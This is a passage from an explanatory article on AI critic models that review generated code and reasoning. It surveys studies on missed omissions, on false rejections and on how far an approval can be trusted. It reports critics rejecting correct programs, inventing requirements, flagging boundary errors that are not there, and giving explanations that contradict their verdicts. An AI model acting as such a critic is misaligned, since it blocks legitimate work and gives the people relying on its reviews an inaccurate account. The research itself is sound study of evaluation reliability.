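| Gemini 2.5 Flash | request and artifact | 20.0% | 35.1% |
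| Gemini 2.5 Flash | artifact | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | request and artifact | 24.9% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | artifact | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | request and artifact | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | artifact | 39.8% | 27.5% |

Song's main test combined the two percentages into one score and compared every condition with the fresh session given only the artifact. Only the second pass differed significantly, scoring lower. Its prompt told the model to start again and concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. A model following this instruction would leave out errors it had already reported, so the low score partly reflects the prompt. In the first run, the two passes together matched 53 of the 150 errors (35%).

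Starting a fresh session made no detectable difference. All four models matched slightly more errors without seeing the request. These differences are also untested, and most of the planted errors could be visible in the artifact alone.

Claude and GPT-5.4 together matched more errors than two Claude sessions did. In the first run, a fresh Claude session matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. They had 35 in common, so together they matched 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together matched 64, or 42.7%. The gain of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% interval 7 to 22). All four reviews used the same prompt, with only the artifact as input.

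The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the strongest reviewer, rather than because the two models differed. It gained only 4 points over two GPT-5.4 reviews, which could be chance. The first run was also favourable. Over all combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions matched between 30.0% and 42.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer in the first run raised the total only to 58.0%.

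There are also several problems with the measurements:

- Nobody audited the automatic matcher by hand. A matching line number is enough for a comment to count, even if the comment describes something else.
- In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English. The matcher compared their keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have credited Claude with too few errors.
- The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output. In one run, 92% of the comments appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded that run, but could not verify the others.
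- Each level of capability is represented by one model, and GPT-5.4 is a later generation than Gemini 2.5. The experiment cannot separate being different from being better.

Song also repeated the pairing comparison on published results from an older benchmark, ReaLMistake. The mixed pair gained half a percentage point, which is compatible with no gain.

The matcher may also fail to credit critics for catching omissions more often than for catching other errors, because a missing feature has no obvious line number. So we need evidence from a test that scores omissions differently.

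### Omissions for people and for models

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one image, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its verdict. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted error. The researchers created omissions by deleting a sentence that the verdict depended on and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap, contradictions by reversing a claim so that it clashed with an earlier one, and hallucinations by adding a plausible detail that was not in the image or description. Each person answered a yes-or-no question about whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, so scoring needed no matcher.

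People flagged 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the hallucinations and 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the detections were probably guesses.

Six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same task. They detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions, 50% to 88% of the hallucinations and 30% to 68% of the omissions. Repeating the call did not help much. In a smaller test with five calls per item, the verifier identified the contradictions every time but missed 58% of the omissions in all five calls.

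The question is somewhat biased against detecting omissions, because a reader who silently fills in the missing step may see no factual or logical error in what remains. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have found the deleted step too obvious to need stating. Human results also vary with the task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study of patient messages drafted by AI, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They take this as a sign that the weakness at catching omissions may be particular to machines. The two human studies together don't settle whether it is.

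For models the pattern is much more consistent. Fox, of the evaluation company Composo, and colleagues tested models that judge medical notes against the transcript of a consultation. They corrected each note against its transcript, then made a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. A working judge should score the flawed copy below the original. Eight versions of the judge did so for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations but only 50% to 63% of the omissions (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

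Small models can catch wrong entries far more often than omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B reviewed lists of acceptable answers and caught 70.6% of the wrong answers that the experimenters had added, but only 10.0% of the right answers they had removed. A model with ten times as many parameters narrowed the gap only by proposing many unsupported additions.

### Why an omission is harder to notice

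A critic can show a contradiction by quoting both halves, and an invented detail by quoting it and saying that nothing in the source supports it. An omission leaves no passage to quote, so the critic needs a list of what the artifact should contain and has to search for each item. If the request is written in ordinary prose, the critic has to extract that list from it first.

A model can fail to use the list even when it is in the input. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. An ordinary file-comparison program does this perfectly. The score combined the share of missing lines that a model named with the share of its answers that were right. The best of the 14 models scored 96% on number sequences, but most scored below 60%, and no model scored above 40% on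 changes to program code. When the experimenters inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored at least 86% on the same kind of material.

Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, which lets a language model look up other parts of its input while it processes a given word. A deleted line leaves nothing to look up. When they put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, because a marker showing where to look would help any reader. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, but the newer studies find the same asymmetry.

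### Turning an omission into an empty field

Engineering pipelines report catching missing items quite routinely, which seems to contradict these results. TopOptAgents' Validator checks for missing values, and WindPilot's rules found many missing files, but in both systems someone had already listed what had to be present. If a problem file must contain a load, a short program can check whether that field is empty. ChatDev's reviewers had similar help, since a method that the programmer has declared but not written still has its name in the code.

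A critic can do the same with an ordinary request by splitting it into separate requirements and filling in a row for each. For the first draft of the shipping-charge program, the checklist looks like this:

| Requirement | Code that implements it | Test order | Required charge | Actual charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders over 50 euros ship free | `if total >= 50: return 0.00` | 60 euros, not a member | 0.00 | 0.00 |
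| Other orders pay 5 euros | `return 5.00` | 50 euros, not a member | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Members pay half | none | 30 euros, member | 2.50 | 5.00 |

A critic asked only whether the program is right can approve it because its four lines look sensible. With the checklist, the critic has to look for code that implements the member rule, which is missing. The test orders also expose the boundary error if they include an order of exactly 50 euros.

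The critic must take the requirements from the request. If it takes them from the program, or from a specification that already omits the member rule, the third row never appears. Discounts are not on the list either, because the owner did not mention them.

How much does a checklist help in practice? Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works in much the same way:

1. A model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note.
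2. A second stage removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. A model checks whether each fact is present in the note.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. The best of the ordinary judges that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be noise. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them one by one, with plenty of room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. A checklist therefore makes a real difference, but even this prompt missed almost two thirds of the notes with an omission.

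Checking each item separately helps more than just giving the judge a list. On the held-out test notes, the plain judge ranked the faulty note below the clean one 57% of the time. This rose to 63% when the judge had the list but still gave one overall score, and to 79% when the pipeline answered for each fact separately. A single omission barely changes an overall score. With about 38 facts on the list, clean notes had an average coverage of 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%, so almost any threshold that catches the faulty notes will also flag many clean ones.

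These methods almost never caught a missing fact when it still appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding dropped from the examination section but mentioned in the conclusion. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 such notes, and the pipeline's rule flagged none. In the shipping program, a comment reading "members pay half" above code with no member discount could mislead a critic in the same way. Asking the critic for the line that halves the charge should help, and running the test order shows whether members pay half.

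A simpler remedy is to tell the critic that omissions count as errors. In a follow-up test by Park and colleagues, the judge detected 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors. Defining the three kinds of error in the prompt raised detection to 79% and left false alarms on sound explanations at 20%. Asking specifically for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

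Prompting helped less with the medical notes. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. This may be because a consultation establishes dozens of facts, some of which a good note can leave out, whereas an explanation of one verdict has only a few steps, so a critic told what to look for can reconstruct what is missing. When Fox and colleagues let their pipeline flag missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the faulty notes but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones.

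### Boundary errors and other bugs in code

Some omissions in code are easy to spot because programmers already know to look for them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026) sorted 349 real bugs into nine types and tested two small models, LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral. Both did best on faulty or missing checks for `None`, Python's empty value, at around 60%. They were right on about 51% of the bugs involving wrong return values, but only 22% and 17% of the complex bugs that involved several components. The models' training data includes thousands of programs that check for `None`, which makes a missing check easier to notice, but it doesn't include this shop's rule that members pay half.

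Jin and Chen tested how well reviewers named the type of bug in faulty programs they had correctly rejected. The reviewers were right in 81% of the cases where the bug was missing logic, a higher rate than for any other type. The figure covers only rejected programs, so it does not show how many omissions the reviewers overlooked. The reviewers also labeled other bugs as missing logic, which makes that label easier to get right.

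None of these studies isolates boundary errors well enough to give a reliable detection rate, but models can find them. In *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026), models looked for bugs in code that no test exercised. Of the 130 bugs that the study validated, 39 concerned input validation, boundaries or special marker values, second only to logic errors with 43. The number of bugs the models missed is unknown.

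Some evidence suggests that the surrounding code affects how well models detect errors. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used models at the technology company Tencent to sort real warnings from false ones in the output of a bug-finding tool. The models often overlooked boundary conditions in code with many loops or deeply nested branches. They did best on division by zero, which follows a simple pattern, and worst on null pointers, the rough equivalent of Python's `None`. The small models had done best on `None` checks, so null errors are not consistently easy to detect. A missing check may be obvious within one function, while a null pointer can require tracing a value through several.

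*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) reports that its system detected 7 of 7 resource-management bugs and 0 of 2 edge-case bugs. The system's "agents" are fixed analysis rules rather than language models, and two cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

Detection also depends on a defect's severity and context. In *CR-Bench* (2026), four agents reviewed proposed changes to real software. They found severe defects more often than minor ones, and did well on structural defects and on faults where components meet. They had more trouble with defects that depended on the wider system, which a reviewer cannot see from the change alone.

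Detection rates can be very high when the program is small and the specification is complete. Eleven of Mahmud's twelve hardware reviewers each accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, far better than any reviewer in Song's experiment. But Mahmud's modules were at most 134 lines long, and the reviewers only had to say whether each one was correct, while Song's reviewers had to name each of five errors. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything would also score well on Mahmud's measure, and some of the twelve rejected more than half of the correct modules. Still, when Mahmud audited the explanations, 94% of the correct rejections cited the real defect.

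Detection rates measured on planted errors are probably too optimistic. In Mahmud's data, reviewers missed 28 of 504 chances to catch a real bug written by a language model, but only 9 of 504 chances to catch a planted bug in the same 42 designs. Each planted bug was a single change, such as a swapped operator, whereas the real bugs were part of plausible-looking code.

The lowest detection rates come from comparing critics with human reviewers on real work. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of files that tell coding agents how to work in a particular software project. Two of the AI reviewers, OpenCode and Claude, raised 3.9% and 3.2% of the human reviewers' concerns. Some of those concerns may have been matters of taste, so these figures are not exactly error detection rates. But in one case the file referred to an old directory that did not exist. The human reviewer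 flagged this error, while OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure.

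## When the critic rejects correct work

A critic can catch more errors simply by rejecting more of what it reads, so a high detection rate means little unless we also know how often it rejects correct work.

Jin and Chen measured both sides for ordinary software. They took over 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired each written requirement with one correct program and one buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement, without running any tests. Each model did this under three prompts:

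1. Answer yes or no.
2. Answer yes or no, then explain the answer.
3. Answer yes or no. After a "no", explain what is wrong and write a corrected program.

### Explanations and fixes

GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it only had to judge them, 58.5% when it also had to explain its judgment, and 73.2% when it had to explain and fix. Requiring an explanation cut its false acceptance rate from 2.4% to zero. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so the explanation prevented 4 false acceptances and caused about 53 extra false rejections. Asking for a fix as well caused another 24 false rejections and prevented no false acceptances.

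All three prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have caused the rejection. More likely, the instruction to explain and repair faults biases a model toward finding some.

The other models did not all react in the same way. These are the rates on HumanEval:

| Model | False rejection: answer / explain / fix | False acceptance: answer / explain / fix |
|---|---|---|
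| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 58.5% / 73.2% | 2.4% / 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 34.1% / 36.0% | 2.4% / 1.2% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 23.2% / 34.1% | 8.5% / 7.3% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 86.6% / 84.1% | 17.1% / 6.7% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% / 31.1% / 48.8% | 6.7% / 14.6% / 4.9% |

Claude showed the same tradeoff as GPT-4o, but to a smaller degree. Gemini's false rejections rose only with the third prompt, and it accepted more faulty programs than Claude or GPT-4o with every prompt. Mistral became more lenient when it had to explain its judgments, and its false acceptances doubled.

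The choice of benchmark mattered as much as the prompt. Claude rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs even when it only had to answer yes or no. Some of those rejections may be reasonable, because Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution can reflect only one of several valid readings of a requirement. They also tried only one wording of each prompt. A strict critic can still miss bugs. On QuixBugs, Llama with the third prompt rejected 77.5% of the correct programs but accepted 30% of the buggy ones.

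### The reasons for 4,190 false rejections

Jin and Chen sorted the explained false rejections from all five models by main reason. The last column below illustrates each reason with a hypothetical rejection of the corrected shipping-charge program, which tests for `total > 50` and halves the charge for members.

| Reason | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague claim of faulty logic | 48.2% | "The discount logic is incomplete", with no order that goes wrong |
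| Invented requirement | 14.1% | The program must reject negative totals |
| Boundary error that is not there | 13.2% | `>` should be `>=` |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | Members should ship free |
| Everything else | 12.8% | The function needs a clearer name |

Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were rare. The critics mostly claimed that the program would do the wrong thing.

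Critics should therefore look for boundary errors, but they also often report ones that do not exist. GPT-4o alone reported 169 of these false alarms. Boundary errors are common in real code, and Jin and Chen suspect that models treat this as evidence against the program they are reading. In the shipping example, the generator correctly changes `>=` to `>` after the critic's first review. If the critic wrongly objects to `>` in its next review, the generator may change it back and restore the original error.

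Running the program on an order of exactly 50 euros settles the dispute. Jin and Chen suggest that critics should have to quote the clause that a program violates and give an input that produces the wrong output. Critics should also list possible risks separately from confirmed violations. Jin and Chen did not test this advice, but it would also prevent many of the vague claims about logic, since a critic with no failing input would have nothing to submit.

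Some explanations contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each explanation with its verdict, and it found 61 contradictions in its own reviews. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected the code but described it as correct. A generator that receives such a review has to revise a program without being told of any fault. Gemini mostly made the opposite error, approving programs while describing defects in them.

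Correct rejections can mislead the generator too. When the models rightly rejected a buggy program under the third prompt, they named the right symptom in their explanations, such as wrong output, at least 91% of the time. They named the right kind of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Running the critic's own fix

Jin and Chen's remedy makes use of the corrected program that the critic writes. Whenever a critic rejects a program and supplies a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. The result determines the verdict:

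- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the critic has damaged a working program, so the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the extra tests may be wrong. The filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and lets the critic judge again with the failed tests in view, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

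Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate under the third prompt fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. No model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points on any benchmark.

The filter can also discard a correct rejection. Suppose a draft of the shipping program handles members properly but still uses `>=` where it should use `>`. The critic rejects the draft and corrects the comparison. If no test has an order of exactly 50 euros, both versions pass with identical outputs, and the filter accepts the faulty draft. Jin and Chen see the same weakness in QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow.

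A bigger problem with the evaluation is that people normally use the benchmark's tests to decide whether a program is correct, so anyone who has those tests could accept the correct programs by running them, without a critic. Even with the filter, GPT-4o rejected 40% of the correct MBPP programs. The remaining false rejections probably come from the extra tests or from rejections without a usable fix. The results support trusting good tests over a critic's opinion, but they don't show how well the filter works with only model-written tests, which are all that many developers who turn to a critic have.

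### A reviewer that cannot block

*ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of six agents that writes programs for standard algorithm problems. During early development, a confident but wrong reviewer kept blocking correct code, so the developers made its comments advisory and let an evaluator, which runs the program against tests, decide whether to accept it.

They also cite JudgeSense, a benchmark that shares an author with ExecuGraph. When JudgeSense reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, judges changed 8.5% to 61.3% of their decisions about a text's coherence, depending on the model. That is a good reason not to rely on a single review, although rating a text's coherence is quite different from checking a program.

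Deekshith and colleagues tested their system without the reviewer, but did not compare an advisory reviewer with a blocking one. Without the reviewer, the system still solved 76.7% of their 30 problems. The design almost guaranteed this, because the reviewer could affect neither the verdict nor the next draft. In their published algorithm, the generator receives the problem, the plan and any error messages from the last run, but not the review. The test therefore doesn't measure the value of the reviewer's comments.

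A simpler system, in which one agent wrote the program and retried after failed tests, did at least as well as the full team and used about a seventh as many tokens. It solved about 83% of the problems, though the difference from the full team's result could be due to chance.

An advisory reviewer makes sense when the tests cover the request. If the shop's tests contain no member orders, a program without the member discount will pass, and a reviewer that detects the omission cannot block the program. ExecuGraph's reviewer would probably miss the omission anyway, because it receives only the code. A compromise would be to let the reviewer block a program only when it supplies a failing test that follows from the request.

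### Invented requirements in newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. The best evidence on newer critics comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 2,458 questions about whether a piece of work met a single criterion. Anthropic's grader has to answer the same kind of question. The work was either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's session, which averaged about 49,000 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and then resolved their disagreements.

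Peng and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a model accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research reports with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding sessions with 89.4%. Against the final labels, the human annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding sessions, about the same as the best models.

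Peng and colleagues examined the leading models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In "partial satisfaction", the model accepts work that meets only part of a criterion. In "requirement expansion", it adds a demand that the criterion does not contain, such as particular wording or reasoning. Requirement expansion is the same error as the invented requirement described earlier, but in models released well after the ones that Jin and Chen tested. Peng and colleagues give no rate for either kind, so we can't tell whether invented requirements have become rarer.

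A critic can reject correct work by inventing a standard. One research report described GitHub's filters for code suggestions that match public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the report did not explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation. Invented standards can also cause false acceptances. One criterion required a coding agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro approved a session in English because the user's prompt was in English.

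A model's strictness can depend on the kind of work. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated conditions that were optional or did not apply as requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more lenient there and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were both lenient, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. A team that picks a critic for its strictness on one kind of work should test it again before using it on another.

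The human annotators had a written rule against adding requirements that the criterion did not state. The prompts that Peng and colleagues gave the models contain no such rule. Adding it would be easy to test, although changes in wording have unpredictable effects. In a test on a fifth of the data, an instruction to accept only explicit and complete satisfaction of a criterion lowered Kimi K2.6's score on coding sessions by 9.2 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8.

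Checking one criterion at a time is a safer improvement. Every model tested did worse on coding sessions when given four or five criteria in one call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. Asking the same model several times and taking a vote usually helped a little. But GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and voting makes the wrong answer more likely on those.

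### What happens to a correct draft

A false rejection sends a correct draft back to the generator. If the generator keeps the draft or makes a harmless change, the loop has only wasted a round. If it acts on the wrong objection, it can introduce a fault, and a loop that keeps only the latest draft cannot recover the correct version. A critic that keeps inventing requirements may never approve anything.

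Researchers have known about this danger since 2023, when Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) summarises its finding that models may miss their own reasoning errors and that naive attempts at correction can make their answers worse. Bilal and colleagues had small open models criticise and revise their own solutions to mathematics problems, and also saw some right answers become wrong. Their method revises eight separate attempts and then takes a vote, so the other attempts can outvote one that revision has made wrong.

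Criticism can lead a model to abandon a correct answer even when it says nothing specific about the problem. In *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models answered science questions and then responded to scripted feedback that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed agreement, but contained no information about the problem. On biology questions, Qwen3-max's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.7% of all questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 7.0%, or about one in seven of its initially right answers. On chemistry and earth science questions, it made slightly more corrections than new errors.

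Xu and colleagues then trained smaller models to respond better to criticism. Rewarding only a correct final answer barely helped. A 9-billion-parameter model went from correcting wrong answers on 2.8% of questions to 3.9%, but it also went from spoiling right answers on 2.7% to 3.7%. A reward based on how the answer changed worked better: +1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for spoiling a right one, +0.6 for keeping a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong. With this reward, and more weight on the reply to the criticism, the model corrected 8.1% and spoiled 1.7%.

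Detailed criticism from capable critics does far more good than harm, at least in mathematics. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had the model Nemotron 3 Super attempt each of the 30 AIME 2026 competition problems 64 times. Four other models reviewed every solution step by step and debated its faults. They flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right answers, about a third. Not all of the 505 were false rejections, since a solution can reach the right answer through a real mistake.

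The generator then solved every flagged problem again, with its old solution and the review in its input. One version of the review explained each fault and how serious it was, while the other only listed the numbers of the faulty steps.

| Review | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explained faults | 181 of 372 (48.7%) | 18 of 505 (3.6%) |
| Step numbers only | 146 of 372 (39.2%) | 27 of 505 (5.3%) |

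The explained review led to more repairs and less damage, and the difference in accuracy between the two versions is too large to be chance. Overall accuracy rose from 80.0% to 88.5% with the explained review. Some of this gain may come from trying again, since Wang and colleagues did not test a retry without review.

Retrying only the solutions that reviewers said had a fatal fault took 338 retries instead of 877, and accuracy still reached 85.3%. Developers who worry about false rejections could use a threshold like this, but more wrong answers would go without a retry.

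The balance also depends on how good the first drafts are. With the explained review, the process repaired 181 of all 384 wrong answers (47.1%) and spoiled 18 of all 1,536 right ones (1.2%). Suppose these two rates stayed the same for a better generator, with a share $p$ of its first answers right. The repairs and the damage would cancel out when

$$0.471\,(1-p) = 0.012\,p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.98$. A generator that is right more often than that would lose accuracy by going through the review. The real threshold is probably lower, because the few mistakes that a better generator still makes are likely to be harder to repair.

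## What an approval is worth

The probability that an approved artifact is correct depends on both the critic's error rates and how often the generator gets that kind of task right.

### The approval formula

Let $p$ be the chance that a draft is correct, $a$ the chance that the critic accepts a correct draft, and $b$ the chance that it accepts a faulty one. Then $b$ is the false acceptance rate and $1-a$ is the false rejection rate. Assume for now that all three stay the same from round to round and that each draft and verdict is independent of the earlier ones.

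A round can end in approval in two ways. The draft is correct and the critic accepts it, with probability $pa$, or the draft is faulty and the critic accepts it anyway, with probability $(1-p)b$. The share of approvals that are right is therefore

$$V = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Without a round limit, the loop takes $1/(pa + (1-p)b)$ rounds on average, for the same reason that a die takes six throws on average to show a six.

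Take a critic with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.05$. It rejects 30% of correct drafts and accepts 5% of faulty ones.

| Chance that a draft is correct | Approvals that are right | Average rounds without a limit | Tasks approved within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 1.6 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 2.3 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 4.1 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 8.7 | 31% |

The critic is equally good in every row, but a draft it approves is much less likely to be correct when the task is harder. At $p = 0.1$, nine drafts in ten are faulty, so the 5% of faulty drafts that the critic misses make up a large part of everything it approves.

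A round limit changes how many tasks get an approval but not what an approval is worth. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for systems that draw $N$ samples and submit one the verifier accepts. As $N$ grows, the share of tasks with a correct submission approaches $V$ but never exceeds it, so Iyengar calls $V$ the precision ceiling.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

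$$\frac{V}{1-V} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{b}.$$

An approval multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by $a/b$, which is 14 for this critic. At $p = 0.1$, the odds rise from 1:9 to 14:9, so an approved draft has a 61% chance of being correct. Eliminating false rejections ($a = 1$) would raise that chance to 69%, while halving false acceptances would raise it to 76%. For approvals to be right 95% of the time at $p = 0.1$, the critic could accept only about 0.4% of faulty drafts.

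Real critics vary widely on this ratio. For GPT-4o with Jin and Chen's yes-or-no prompt, it was about 31 on HumanEval. Iyengar found that eight model judges accepted, on average, 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, which gives a ratio of 1.8. At those rates, an approval would be right 73% of the time at $p = 0.6$ and 17% of the time at $p = 0.1$.

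A critic can have a low overall error rate and still accept most wrong answers, if most of the answers it checks are right. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked their answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a check went wrong were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that odds ratio, a critic that rejects only 5% of correct answers accepts about 75% of wrong ones.

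### Easy tasks leave the loop first

The formula uses a single $p$, but tasks differ in difficulty, which matters a lot over several rounds. In an example from mathematics that Iyengar gives, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from one test set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

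Suppose that half of all tasks have $p = 0.6$ and the other half have $p = 0.1$, with the same critic as before. The easy tasks get approved early, so hard tasks make up more and more of what remains:

| Round in which the critic approves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals that are right | 88% | 85% | 82% | 78% | 74% | 63% |

A tenth-round approval deserves much less trust than a first-round one, even though neither the generator nor the critic has changed.

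Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in real programs. Their generators wrote up to 200 programs for each HumanEval task, and the benchmark's original tests served as the critic. A much larger hidden set of tests showed which of the accepted programs were correct. The more attempts a model needed before a program passed the original tests, the more likely that program was to be wrong.

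They also asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong programs do harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests received a fixed penalty, and no program at all scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even though they treated computing as free. In the mixed example above, a fourth-round approval is right 78% of the time, so with the same penalty its expected score is $0.78 - 4 \times 0.22 \approx -0.1$, and the best limit is three rounds. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, the share of wrong programs grew slowly and the best limit was often much higher, which Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

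Stroebl and colleagues showed that a weak model cannot match a strong one by making more attempts if its accepted programs are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. Many researchers at the time had hoped that enough attempts would suffice. Several models in the study could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) later extended the result by comparing automatic marking of mathematics answers with marking by hand. The gap between the two persisted at every number of samples and was larger on harder benchmarks.

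Iyengar found that $b$ depends on the generator. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they reported that a larger share of weaker models' passing programs are wrong. Both findings can be true, because Iyengar's finding concerns $b$ and theirs concerns $1 - V$. Suppose the weak model writes a correct program 5% of the time and the strong one 90% of the time, and the tests never reject a correct program. At the acceptance rates above, 22% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

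A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, so a team that upgrades its generator should measure the critic again. If the critic gives a score, moving the pass mark can fix part of the problem. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models let through more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. After Iyengar reset the mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still let through more wrong answers from the larger model.

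The critic's error rates also vary from task to task. Iyengar used average error rates on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, to predict the gain from using nine verdicts instead of one. With 64 samples per question, the predicted gain was 10 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Using each question's own error rates instead lowered the prediction to 4.6.

### Tasks that both agents misread

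Independence fails most seriously when the generator and critic make the same mistake on a task every time. If both read "over 50 euros" as "50 euros or more", every draft of the shipping program that the critic considers correct will be wrong at exactly 50 euros.

Suppose this happens on 20% of tasks, and the other 80% follow the first case, with $p = 0.6$. On the misread tasks the loop runs as usual, except that both agents work from the wrong reading, so every approval is wrong. The share of wrong approvals is

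$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.045 \approx 0.24.$$

About 24% of the approved artifacts are wrong, compared with 4.5% when the generator and critic share no misreadings. More rounds do not lower that figure, because each new draft and review uses the same wrong reading. Rejecting every draft that broke the request as the critic understood it would lower the figure only to 20%.

Asking for more verdicts doesn't necessarily help. In Iyengar's analysis, a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such verdicts. The majority accepted 95.5% of the correct answers, up from 93.1%, but also 53.4% of the wrong ones, up from 50.7%, so the ratio $a/b$ fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the majority accepted a quarter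 fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than a single verdict did. A vote makes approvals more reliable only if it raises $a/b$, which a team can check on a sample of work with known errors.

### Feedback that improves the next draft

Holding $p$ constant in the formula can also be too pessimistic, because a generator that reads a useful comment should do better on its next attempt.

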